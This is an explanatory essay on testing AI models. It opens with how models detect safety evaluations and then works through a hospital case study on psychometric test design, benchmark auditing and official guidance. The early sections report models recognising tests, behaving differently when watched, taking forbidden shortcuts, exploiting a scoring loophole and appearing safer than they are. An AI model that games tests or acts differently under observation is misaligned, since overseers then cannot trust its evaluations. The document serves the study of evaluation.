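Keeping questions secret doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

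Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models. The finding came from Neo Research, whose tests covered Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance and argues that it matters more than awareness. Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations and tasks. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked the model's recognition of the test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43%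 figure is lower than AISI's partly because it excludes passing thoughts that weren't linked to a choice. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

The size of the effect determines whether a test result says anything about ordinary use. Suppose that a model takes forbidden shortcuts 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real tasks, the rates will be

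in the test: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

in use: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%

Running the test more often would only give a more precise estimate of the 8.5%. Generalizability theory would treat being tested as a source of variance, but the tester has never varied it, so its effect can't be estimated from test results alone. The tester could compare runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it didn't, but at a rate of 96%, only 40 runs in 1,000 would be in the second group. Those 40 might also involve unusual tasks, and a model may recognise a test without saying so.

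### How recognition changes behaviour

People also behave differently when someone is testing them. Job applicants give flattering answers to personality questionnaires, and most drivers are more careful on their driving test than a year later. This is a problem for tests of what someone usually does, which include most AI safety tests. It doesn't harm tests of what someone can do, since students try harder when they know an exam counts.

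The direction of the bias from recognizing a test is harder to predict for language models than for job applicants, nearly all of whom want the job. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use, in which a model working on a long task encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

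Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling a model what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, and naming a false purpose lowered it. A model may misunderstand a test's purpose, for example by mistaking a restriction for part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. People make similar mistakes when they look for a trick in a simple question, but they seldom do so throughout a test.

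A small experiment on a newer model found the more familiar bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt, saying the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%. The line told the models both that they were being tested and what the test was about, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The experiment used only one task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most telling of the changes in an earlier post. In peralice's own description, the work is tentative.

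Fable 5.2 also took far fewer shortcuts than other models across peralice's set of such traps. But it exploited an accidental loophole in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. If that pattern holds on more tasks, a low rate of shortcuts on obvious traps would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody has set a trap.

A model might also be unusually cautious during a safety test and so look safer than it is. Rivera and colleagues found that statistics on unusual answer patterns can detect some models that follow an instruction to act this way, but they have not shown that this works on models trained to avoid detection.

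Better statistics can't replace observations of the model in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its tests and real use directly, which it can do because it sees how people use its models. An outside evaluator testing a model before release has no real use to compare with.

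## What a sound testing practice would require

A hospital that wants to use a model can compare its test results with the model's work on its own wards, which an outside evaluator can't do before release. Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn each discharge note, the long record that a doctor writes when a patient leaves, into a one-page summary for the patient's family doctor. To test a model for this job, the hospital would take these steps:

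1. State the decision and the claim behind it.
2. Define what the test should measure and what it leaves out.
3. Plan the mix of notes and the type of item.
4. Write and review the items.
5. Try them out on a justified sample of models.
6. Analyse the results item by item.
7. Check how many abilities the scores reflect.
8. Estimate how precise scores are near the likely cut score, or pass mark.
9. Compare scores with an outcome outside the test.
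10. Set the cut score by a stated method.
11. Fix the conditions of testing.
12. Protect the items.
13. Link new versions of the test to old ones.
14. Retire the test when the evidence for it lapses.

The hospital and all its figures are invented.

### The decision and the claim

Ward doctors now write the summaries. The hospital has to decide whether to let the model write them instead, with a doctor checking each one before it goes out. To approve this, the hospital would have to believe that enough of the model's summaries will contain everything the family doctor needs and nothing false.

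*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence an evaluator needs depends on how far the claim is from what the test measured. The claim may be about something observable, such as the accuracy of summaries, or a construct, such as clinical reasoning. The table applies this scheme to three claims a salesperson might make to the hospital.

| Claim | What the score measures | Main evidence needed |
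|---|---|---|
| The model summarises this hospital's notes accurately | The same thing, on a sample of notes | The sample covers the hospital's cases, and the results hold on other wards and in later months |
| The model will summarise accurately because it did well on a medical exam | Something else that is observable | Also, exam scores predict the quality of summaries |
| The model is good at clinical reasoning | One sign of a construct | Also, the items belong together, and the scores agree with other measures of reasoning and differ from measures of mere recall |

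Their worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Experts wrote the questions, so a high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, although the benchmark may miss some topics. To extend the claim to scientific questions in general, researchers would have to compare GPQA scores with results on something like real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning would also require evidence that the scores reflect more than specialist knowledge.

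Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues don't treat every kind of evidence as part of construct validity, so the hospital can defend a narrow claim about summaries without settling whether the model understands medicine. But Salaudeen and colleagues offer no rule for how much evidence is enough, and they describe their own ratings of the GPQA claims as subjective. They recommend that everyone involved agree at the start on how much risk is acceptable, demand stronger evidence where errors would do more harm, and publish the reasons for the decision.

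### Planning and writing the items

The hospital might define its construct as accurate and complete summarising of typed discharge notes for adults. This definition excludes children's wards, handwritten notes and any medical advice from the model. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the network of AI safety institutes, advises evaluators to state such exclusions and to measure the parts of a construct separately. The hospital would measure omissions and false statements separately, and a summary would pass only if it had no serious fault of either kind.

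The content plan fixes how many notes of each kind the test contains. If changes to blood-thinning drugs affect 10% of discharges but cause many of the worst mistakes, the hospital might devote 100 of its 400 notes to them. It then has to weight the results, because a model that passes 80% of these notes and 95% of the others scores 91.25% on the test but would pass 93.5% of the hospital's ordinary mix of notes.

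Multiple-choice questions about the notes would be easy to mark, but answering them is a different task from writing a summary. The International Network warns that automatic marking tempts evaluators to test whatever a machine can score. If the hospital uses another language model as the grader, it should check the grader against clinicians' judgements on a representative sample. A lenient grader could easily change the decision. Suppose it passes every good summary and half of the faulty ones. A model with 86% good summaries would then score

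86% + 0.5 × 14% = 93%

For each note, two clinicians independently list the facts that a summary must contain, and a third settles their differences. Reviewers also check that each fact is in the note. This check is needed because medical benchmarks contain questions about photographs and charts that their makers never supplied, as *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports.

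The hospital will also need separate notes for adjusting its instructions to the model. The International Network suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. That split would leave about 100 of 400 notes for the final score, too few for a close decision. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more. The hospital would do better to write another 100 notes for tuning and keep all 400 for the test.

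### Trying out the items

Even if the hospital is choosing between only three or four models, it needs to test more than that to find out whether its items work. Truong, Tu and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large ones, with new models added every quarter. Estimates of item properties will still be rough, because this is a small sample by the standards of human testing and many of the models are related. If privacy rules keep the hospital from sending real notes to outside companies, it can run open models on its own computers or have clinicians write realistic notes about imaginary patients.

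Some ward doctors should also summarise a share of the notes. If their summaries pass 88% of the time under the same marking, a model that passes 90% of the time compares well with current practice.

The hospital then computes two statistics for each item. Difficulty, in this simple form, is the share of models that pass. Discrimination is the correlation between passing the item and the score on all the other items. It should be positive, because models that do well elsewhere should be more likely to pass. Suppose 40 models are tested, and 8 of the 20 strongest pass the item for one note while 15 of the 20 weakest do. The clinicians reread their list for it and find that the list requires a drug the patient had stopped taking, which the stronger models had correctly left out.

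*Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these statistics to check the claims made for MMLU-Pro, whose developers added answer options and expert review to make it harder and less noisy than MMLU. The paper analyses 567 MMLU items using results from 66 models from before November 2023, and 1,000 MMLU-Pro items using results from 72 models from after June 2024. Far fewer MMLU-Pro items had low or negative discrimination. But many were already very easy for the newer models, and some separated strong models from weak ones poorly despite expert review.

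The difficulties of the two benchmarks aren't comparable, because different models took them. Discrimination also depends on the sample, because correlations are higher when models differ more in strength. The change of models could therefore explain part of the apparent improvement. To isolate the effect of better items, someone would have to run the same models on both benchmarks.

### How well statistics find faulty questions

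Truong, Tu and colleagues tested this kind of screening on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, MedQA, several parts of MMLU and a set of Thai school and professional exams. If a total score captures what matters about a model, a model that passes one item should be more likely to pass any other. They flagged the 50 items in each benchmark whose results agreed least with the rest and gave them to suitable reviewers, such as two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged items had real faults.

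On GSM8K, earlier reviewers had judged 88 of the 997 items invalid, so 50 random items would contain four or five of those. An expert who checked the statistically flagged items found another 16. The earlier review had looked for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, but many of the remaining faults were in the automatic grading, which, for example, failed to match "3 PM" with "15:00".

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) tested 114 models on seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. It used a four-parameter curve, which adds a ceiling to the usual floor, difficulty and discrimination. The ceiling is the chance that an extremely strong model gives the official answer. For each item, the paper fitted one curve with the ceiling fixed at 1 and another with it fixed at 0. If the second fits better, stronger models give the official answer less often, which suggests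 that the answer is wrong.

GPT-5.4 judged the official answer wrong in 95% of the 200 most suspicious items, not counting items with no single best answer. In one item, the answer marked as better was that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. But GPT-5.4 reached its verdicts by weighing the judgements of several strong models, and the method also flags items when strong models disagree with the official answer. The verdicts are therefore not independent of the method, and human reviewers might confirm fewer of the errors.

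A simpler method, which a hospital could run in a spreadsheet, did nearly as well. It ranked items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the official answer, and had 91.5% precision in the top 200.

Neither method finds every faulty item. Land and Bikel's indicator flagged 874 items, and 81% of them, about 710, were mislabelled or had no single best answer. The same was true of 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items, or about 550. The indicator also becomes less accurate with fewer models. Precision in the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

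A person needs to review flagged items, because a valid item can produce an odd result. An item may require a separate skill, or strong models may share a mistake that weak ones avoid by guessing. If the hospital deleted every note that strong models failed, it might remove the cases in which those models are dangerous.

### Dimensions and precision

Item results can also show that a test measures something its makers didn't intend. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues applied factor analysis to 1,000 items from a simple deduction task. For instance, a model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily fears. The items fell into three clusters according to their correct answer, such as "mouse" or "wolf". Some of the differences between models therefore seem to come from a preference for naming certain animals rather than from skill at deduction.

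The hospital should check in the same way whether models that omit more also make more false statements. If models that omit less tend to invent more, a single score would hide this trade-off, and the hospital should set a separate limit for each fault.

It must also know how precise the scores are where the decision is made. Suppose it expects to require about 90%. The standard error of a score near that level on 400 notes is

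√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 points. A model that scores 92% has a 95% interval of roughly 89% to 95%, so its true rate could be below the requirement. To keep the chance of passing a model whose true rate is exactly 90% to about 5%, the hospital would have to ask for 92.5%. With 100 notes, it would have to ask for about 95%.

Under the Rasch model, a note that a borderline model passes half the time gives nearly three times as much information as one it passes 90% of the time (0.25 against 0.09). A test of hard notes could therefore be much shorter. But those notes wouldn't be typical, so the hospital would need accurate item curves to work out how a model with a given score would perform on the wards. With results from only 30 or 40 models, an ordinary mix of notes is safer.

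Measuring the rate of rare, dangerous errors takes far more notes. If a model makes no such error in n notes, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 400 notes, that is 0.75%, or one patient in 133. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 notes without a dangerous error. No test of ordinary length can show that, which is a reason to keep the doctor's check.

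### Criterion evidence and the cut score

Before relying on the test, the hospital should check whether the test's results match family doctors' experience. For three months, the model could draft summaries that only the trial's staff use, while ward doctors write the official ones. The clinicians would mark 300 drafts by the method used in the test, and family doctors who don't know the marks would then look for serious problems. If they found problems in 4 of the 270 drafts that passed (1.5%) and 12 of the 30 that failed (40%), the marking would be useful for identifying drafts with problems that matter to family doctors. If the rates were similar, the hospital would have to rewrite its lists of required facts, however reliable the scores were.

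The hospital should also observe how ward doctors check the summaries. After a month of good ones, doctors may stop reading closely and send out the few bad ones. Test scores can't provide this evidence about the consequences of using the test.

Exam boards often set cut scores by a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Judges picture a candidate who is only just good enough and estimate the chance that this candidate would pass each item. The sum of a judge's estimates is that judge's expected score for a borderline candidate, and the cut score is the average of these sums across judges. The table shows this calculation for four notes.

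| Note | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine hip replacement | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Heart failure, two drugs changed | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Kidney injury, one test result still due | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Long stay, contradictory entries | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | 93% | 87% | 90% | 90% |

The three judges' results have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the standard error of the average is 3/√3, or 1.7 points. With twelve judges who disagreed as much, it would be 0.9 points. The hospital should report this uncertainty with the cut score, which is a considered opinion about what is good enough.

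Angoff's method is harder to apply to models. Senior doctors can picture a barely competent junior because they have supervised some, but few have supervised a barely adequate language model, which might handle the contradictory entries and then fail on the hip replacement. Judges should therefore see which notes the trial models failed and be able to revise their estimates, as many exam boards already allow after showing judges candidates' results. They could also estimate how many faulty summaries a borderline set could contain and still be safe for a family doctor to work with.

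In an average, easy successes can also offset a disastrous failure, so the hospital should set a separate limit on dangerous errors. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold ignores the consequences of a wrong decision. They recommend three possible outcomes: the evidence satisfies the agreed tolerance for risk, it has specific gaps that safeguards and a date for retesting can cover, or it is inadequate. A model that scored 91% might get the second outcome, with a full check of every note about blood thinners as a safeguard.

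### Conditions of testing and the Evaluation Card

A model's score depends on the conditions of the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because the evaluators had used different testing software. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the company that runs it, the prompt, the settings and the complete logs, including the grader's. The company matters because the same model can perform differently when a different company runs it.

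The hospital should test the model with the same instructions and software it will use in practice. Notes that arrive in the usual format and through the usual system also give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card has four parts, which the hospital might fill in like this:

| Part of the card | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of capability | A higher score means that more of the hospital's notes get a safe summary. It doesn't mean greater medical ability. |
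| Structure of the task | Omissions and false statements are separate, and a summary must avoid both to pass. |
| Sources of systematic variation | The prompt, model version and software stay fixed. The score averages over patients, the doctors who wrote the notes, and repeated runs. |
| Robustness checks | Staff also rank the models by Rasch ability and by each kind of fault, and explain any change in order. |

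The third entry keeps the prompt fixed, although Jo and Wilson suggest averaging over several phrasings. The hospital will use one set of instructions, so the score should include their effect. The test must also include notes written in different ways, because the doctors' notes will vary in use.

The card makes assumptions visible, but it has no entry for criterion evidence or the cut score. An evaluator could fill it in perfectly for a test that predicts nothing, so it works best alongside a claim-by-claim review like the one by Salaudeen and colleagues.

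### Protecting, linking and retiring the test

The hospital should keep the notes and lists of required facts private and limit how often a developer can submit a model. Errors in a test's official answers can help reveal a leak. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong official answers they had detected on tests of preferences between responses, compared with 38% for similar models. The model might have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers might have adapted it too closely to them. The results can't show which explanation is correct.

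New versions of an exam are rarely exactly as hard as old ones, so exam boards usually repeat some questions to compare them. Suppose last year's candidates averaged 70% on both the repeated questions and the rest of the exam, while this year's average 74% on the repeated questions and 71% on the new ones. This year's candidates appear to be 4 points stronger, so the new questions must be about 3 points harder, and the board lowers the cut score to compensate. If the repeated questions have leaked, the candidates only look stronger, and the board lowers the cut score by mistake.

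With AI systems, the hospital can instead give both versions of the test to the same models, so no question has to appear in both. An open model stored on the hospital's computers doesn't learn or forget between versions. If ten such models average 87% on the old version and 84% on the new one, the new version is about 3 points harder for them, and a cut score of 90% becomes about 87%. The models should score close to the cut score, because the difference between versions may be larger or smaller for weaker models.

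A test should have an end date and conditions for ending it earlier. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues mention RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output that could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023 but was still widely used in safety research beyond 2024. The hospital's test would end early if nearly every candidate model passed, if a new records system changed how doctors write notes, or if item statistics shifted in a way that suggested the questions had leaked. The hospital can keep using the test after a model is updated, but it must test the new version because the old results no longer apply.

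### What carries over from human testing

The hospital can borrow the early steps almost unchanged, because stating a claim, planning content, reviewing items and gathering criterion evidence require the same work whether a person or a model takes the test. Piloting, cut scores, linking and the conditions of testing need the changes already described, because models are few and related to one another, and a software change can alter a model.

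Some methods have no real counterpart in human testing. A person who has summarised a clinical note remembers it, but a model in a new session doesn't, so testers can give it the same note again with one detail changed. If they add kidney disease, a warning about painkillers should appear in the summary, and if they only reorder the paragraphs, nothing important should change. Comparing the summaries gives direct evidence about what produces the model's answers.

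Testers can also repeat a note as often as they like, though the benefit is limited. Suppose that of the variance of 0.09 in single results, 0.06 comes from differences between notes and 0.03 from chance variation between runs. Unlimited repetition of all 400 notes removes only the second part and reduces the standard error from 1.5 points to

√(0.06 / 400) = 0.012

or 1.2 points. Adding 200 new notes, with one run each, would achieve the same.

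Finally, testers can retrain their test-takers. The hospital could train a copy of an open model on 200 of its notes and the approved summaries, and test it on the other 200. The rise in its score would show how much a developer could gain from practice on similar notes. The hospital could also train another copy on the test notes to learn how a leak would affect scores. Outsiders usually can't retrain the strongest commercial models. They also can't store copies of them, so they depend on the developers to keep old versions available.

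### Official guidance

Official advice covers some of these steps in detail and leaves others out. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with findings from their work on the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

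The International Network's guidance of July 2026 builds on that draft. It covers prompts, graders, logs and software faults thoroughly, but explicitly excludes how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results. It would help the hospital with the conditions of testing, but not with piloting items or setting a cut score. The guidance also mentions a stricter rule in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

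Another NIST report, AI 800-3, brings official advice closer to psychometrics. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that includes a version of the Rasch model, and applies them to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models separate the sources of variance in the scores, estimate the difficulty of each item, and often give more precise estimates of uncertainty than simpler methods.

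Another NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, has organisations start with their objectives and then decide what to measure, as Corporate Compliance Insights explains. The publication warns compliance staff that a passing score can create "the wrong kind of confidence". The hospital would have that kind of confidence if it treated 90% as approval of the model for every kind of medical writing.

### Who holds the items, publishes results and audits them

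If two clinicians each spend half an hour on every note, 400 notes take 400 hours of their time. Twelve judges who each spend a minute on every note add 80 hours. Sixty trial models, each summarizing every note, produce 24,000 summaries to mark. One hospital could hardly justify this work for a single purchase, but fifty could share it. Each would still have to check that the shared notes resemble its own and run a local trial.

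A shared test must be kept by an organization that doesn't sell models or gain from a particular result. NIST has started to do this in other fields. Its voluntary AI Technology Evaluation tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026).

Item-level results should be public as far as possible, since outsiders can't check individual items if they see only an average score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues have built a repository for these results, OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 benchmark datasets and over 8 million scored responses. Batzner and colleagues offer a shared format and a collection covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Their records show whether the developer or an independent party ran each evaluation, but item-level files are optional.

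Jiang, Zhang and colleagues prefer publishing test items to keeping them secret, because secrecy gives the data's owners an advantage and more readers could help detect contamination. That is persuasive for benchmarks already on the internet, but the hospitals' test would lose its value if developers could train on it. The test's holder could instead publish a table of passes and fails that identifies each note only by a code number. Outsiders could use the table to calculate each item's difficulty and discrimination and to run Land and Bikel's check for wrong answers, without seeing any patient's note.

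Someone has to read a note to learn why it gives odd results. An independent auditor could read the notes in confidence, review a sample of the items, regrade some of the stored summaries and compare the results with the original grader's. The auditor would need the full logs and access to the exact model version tested, so the hospitals should require both in the purchase contract.
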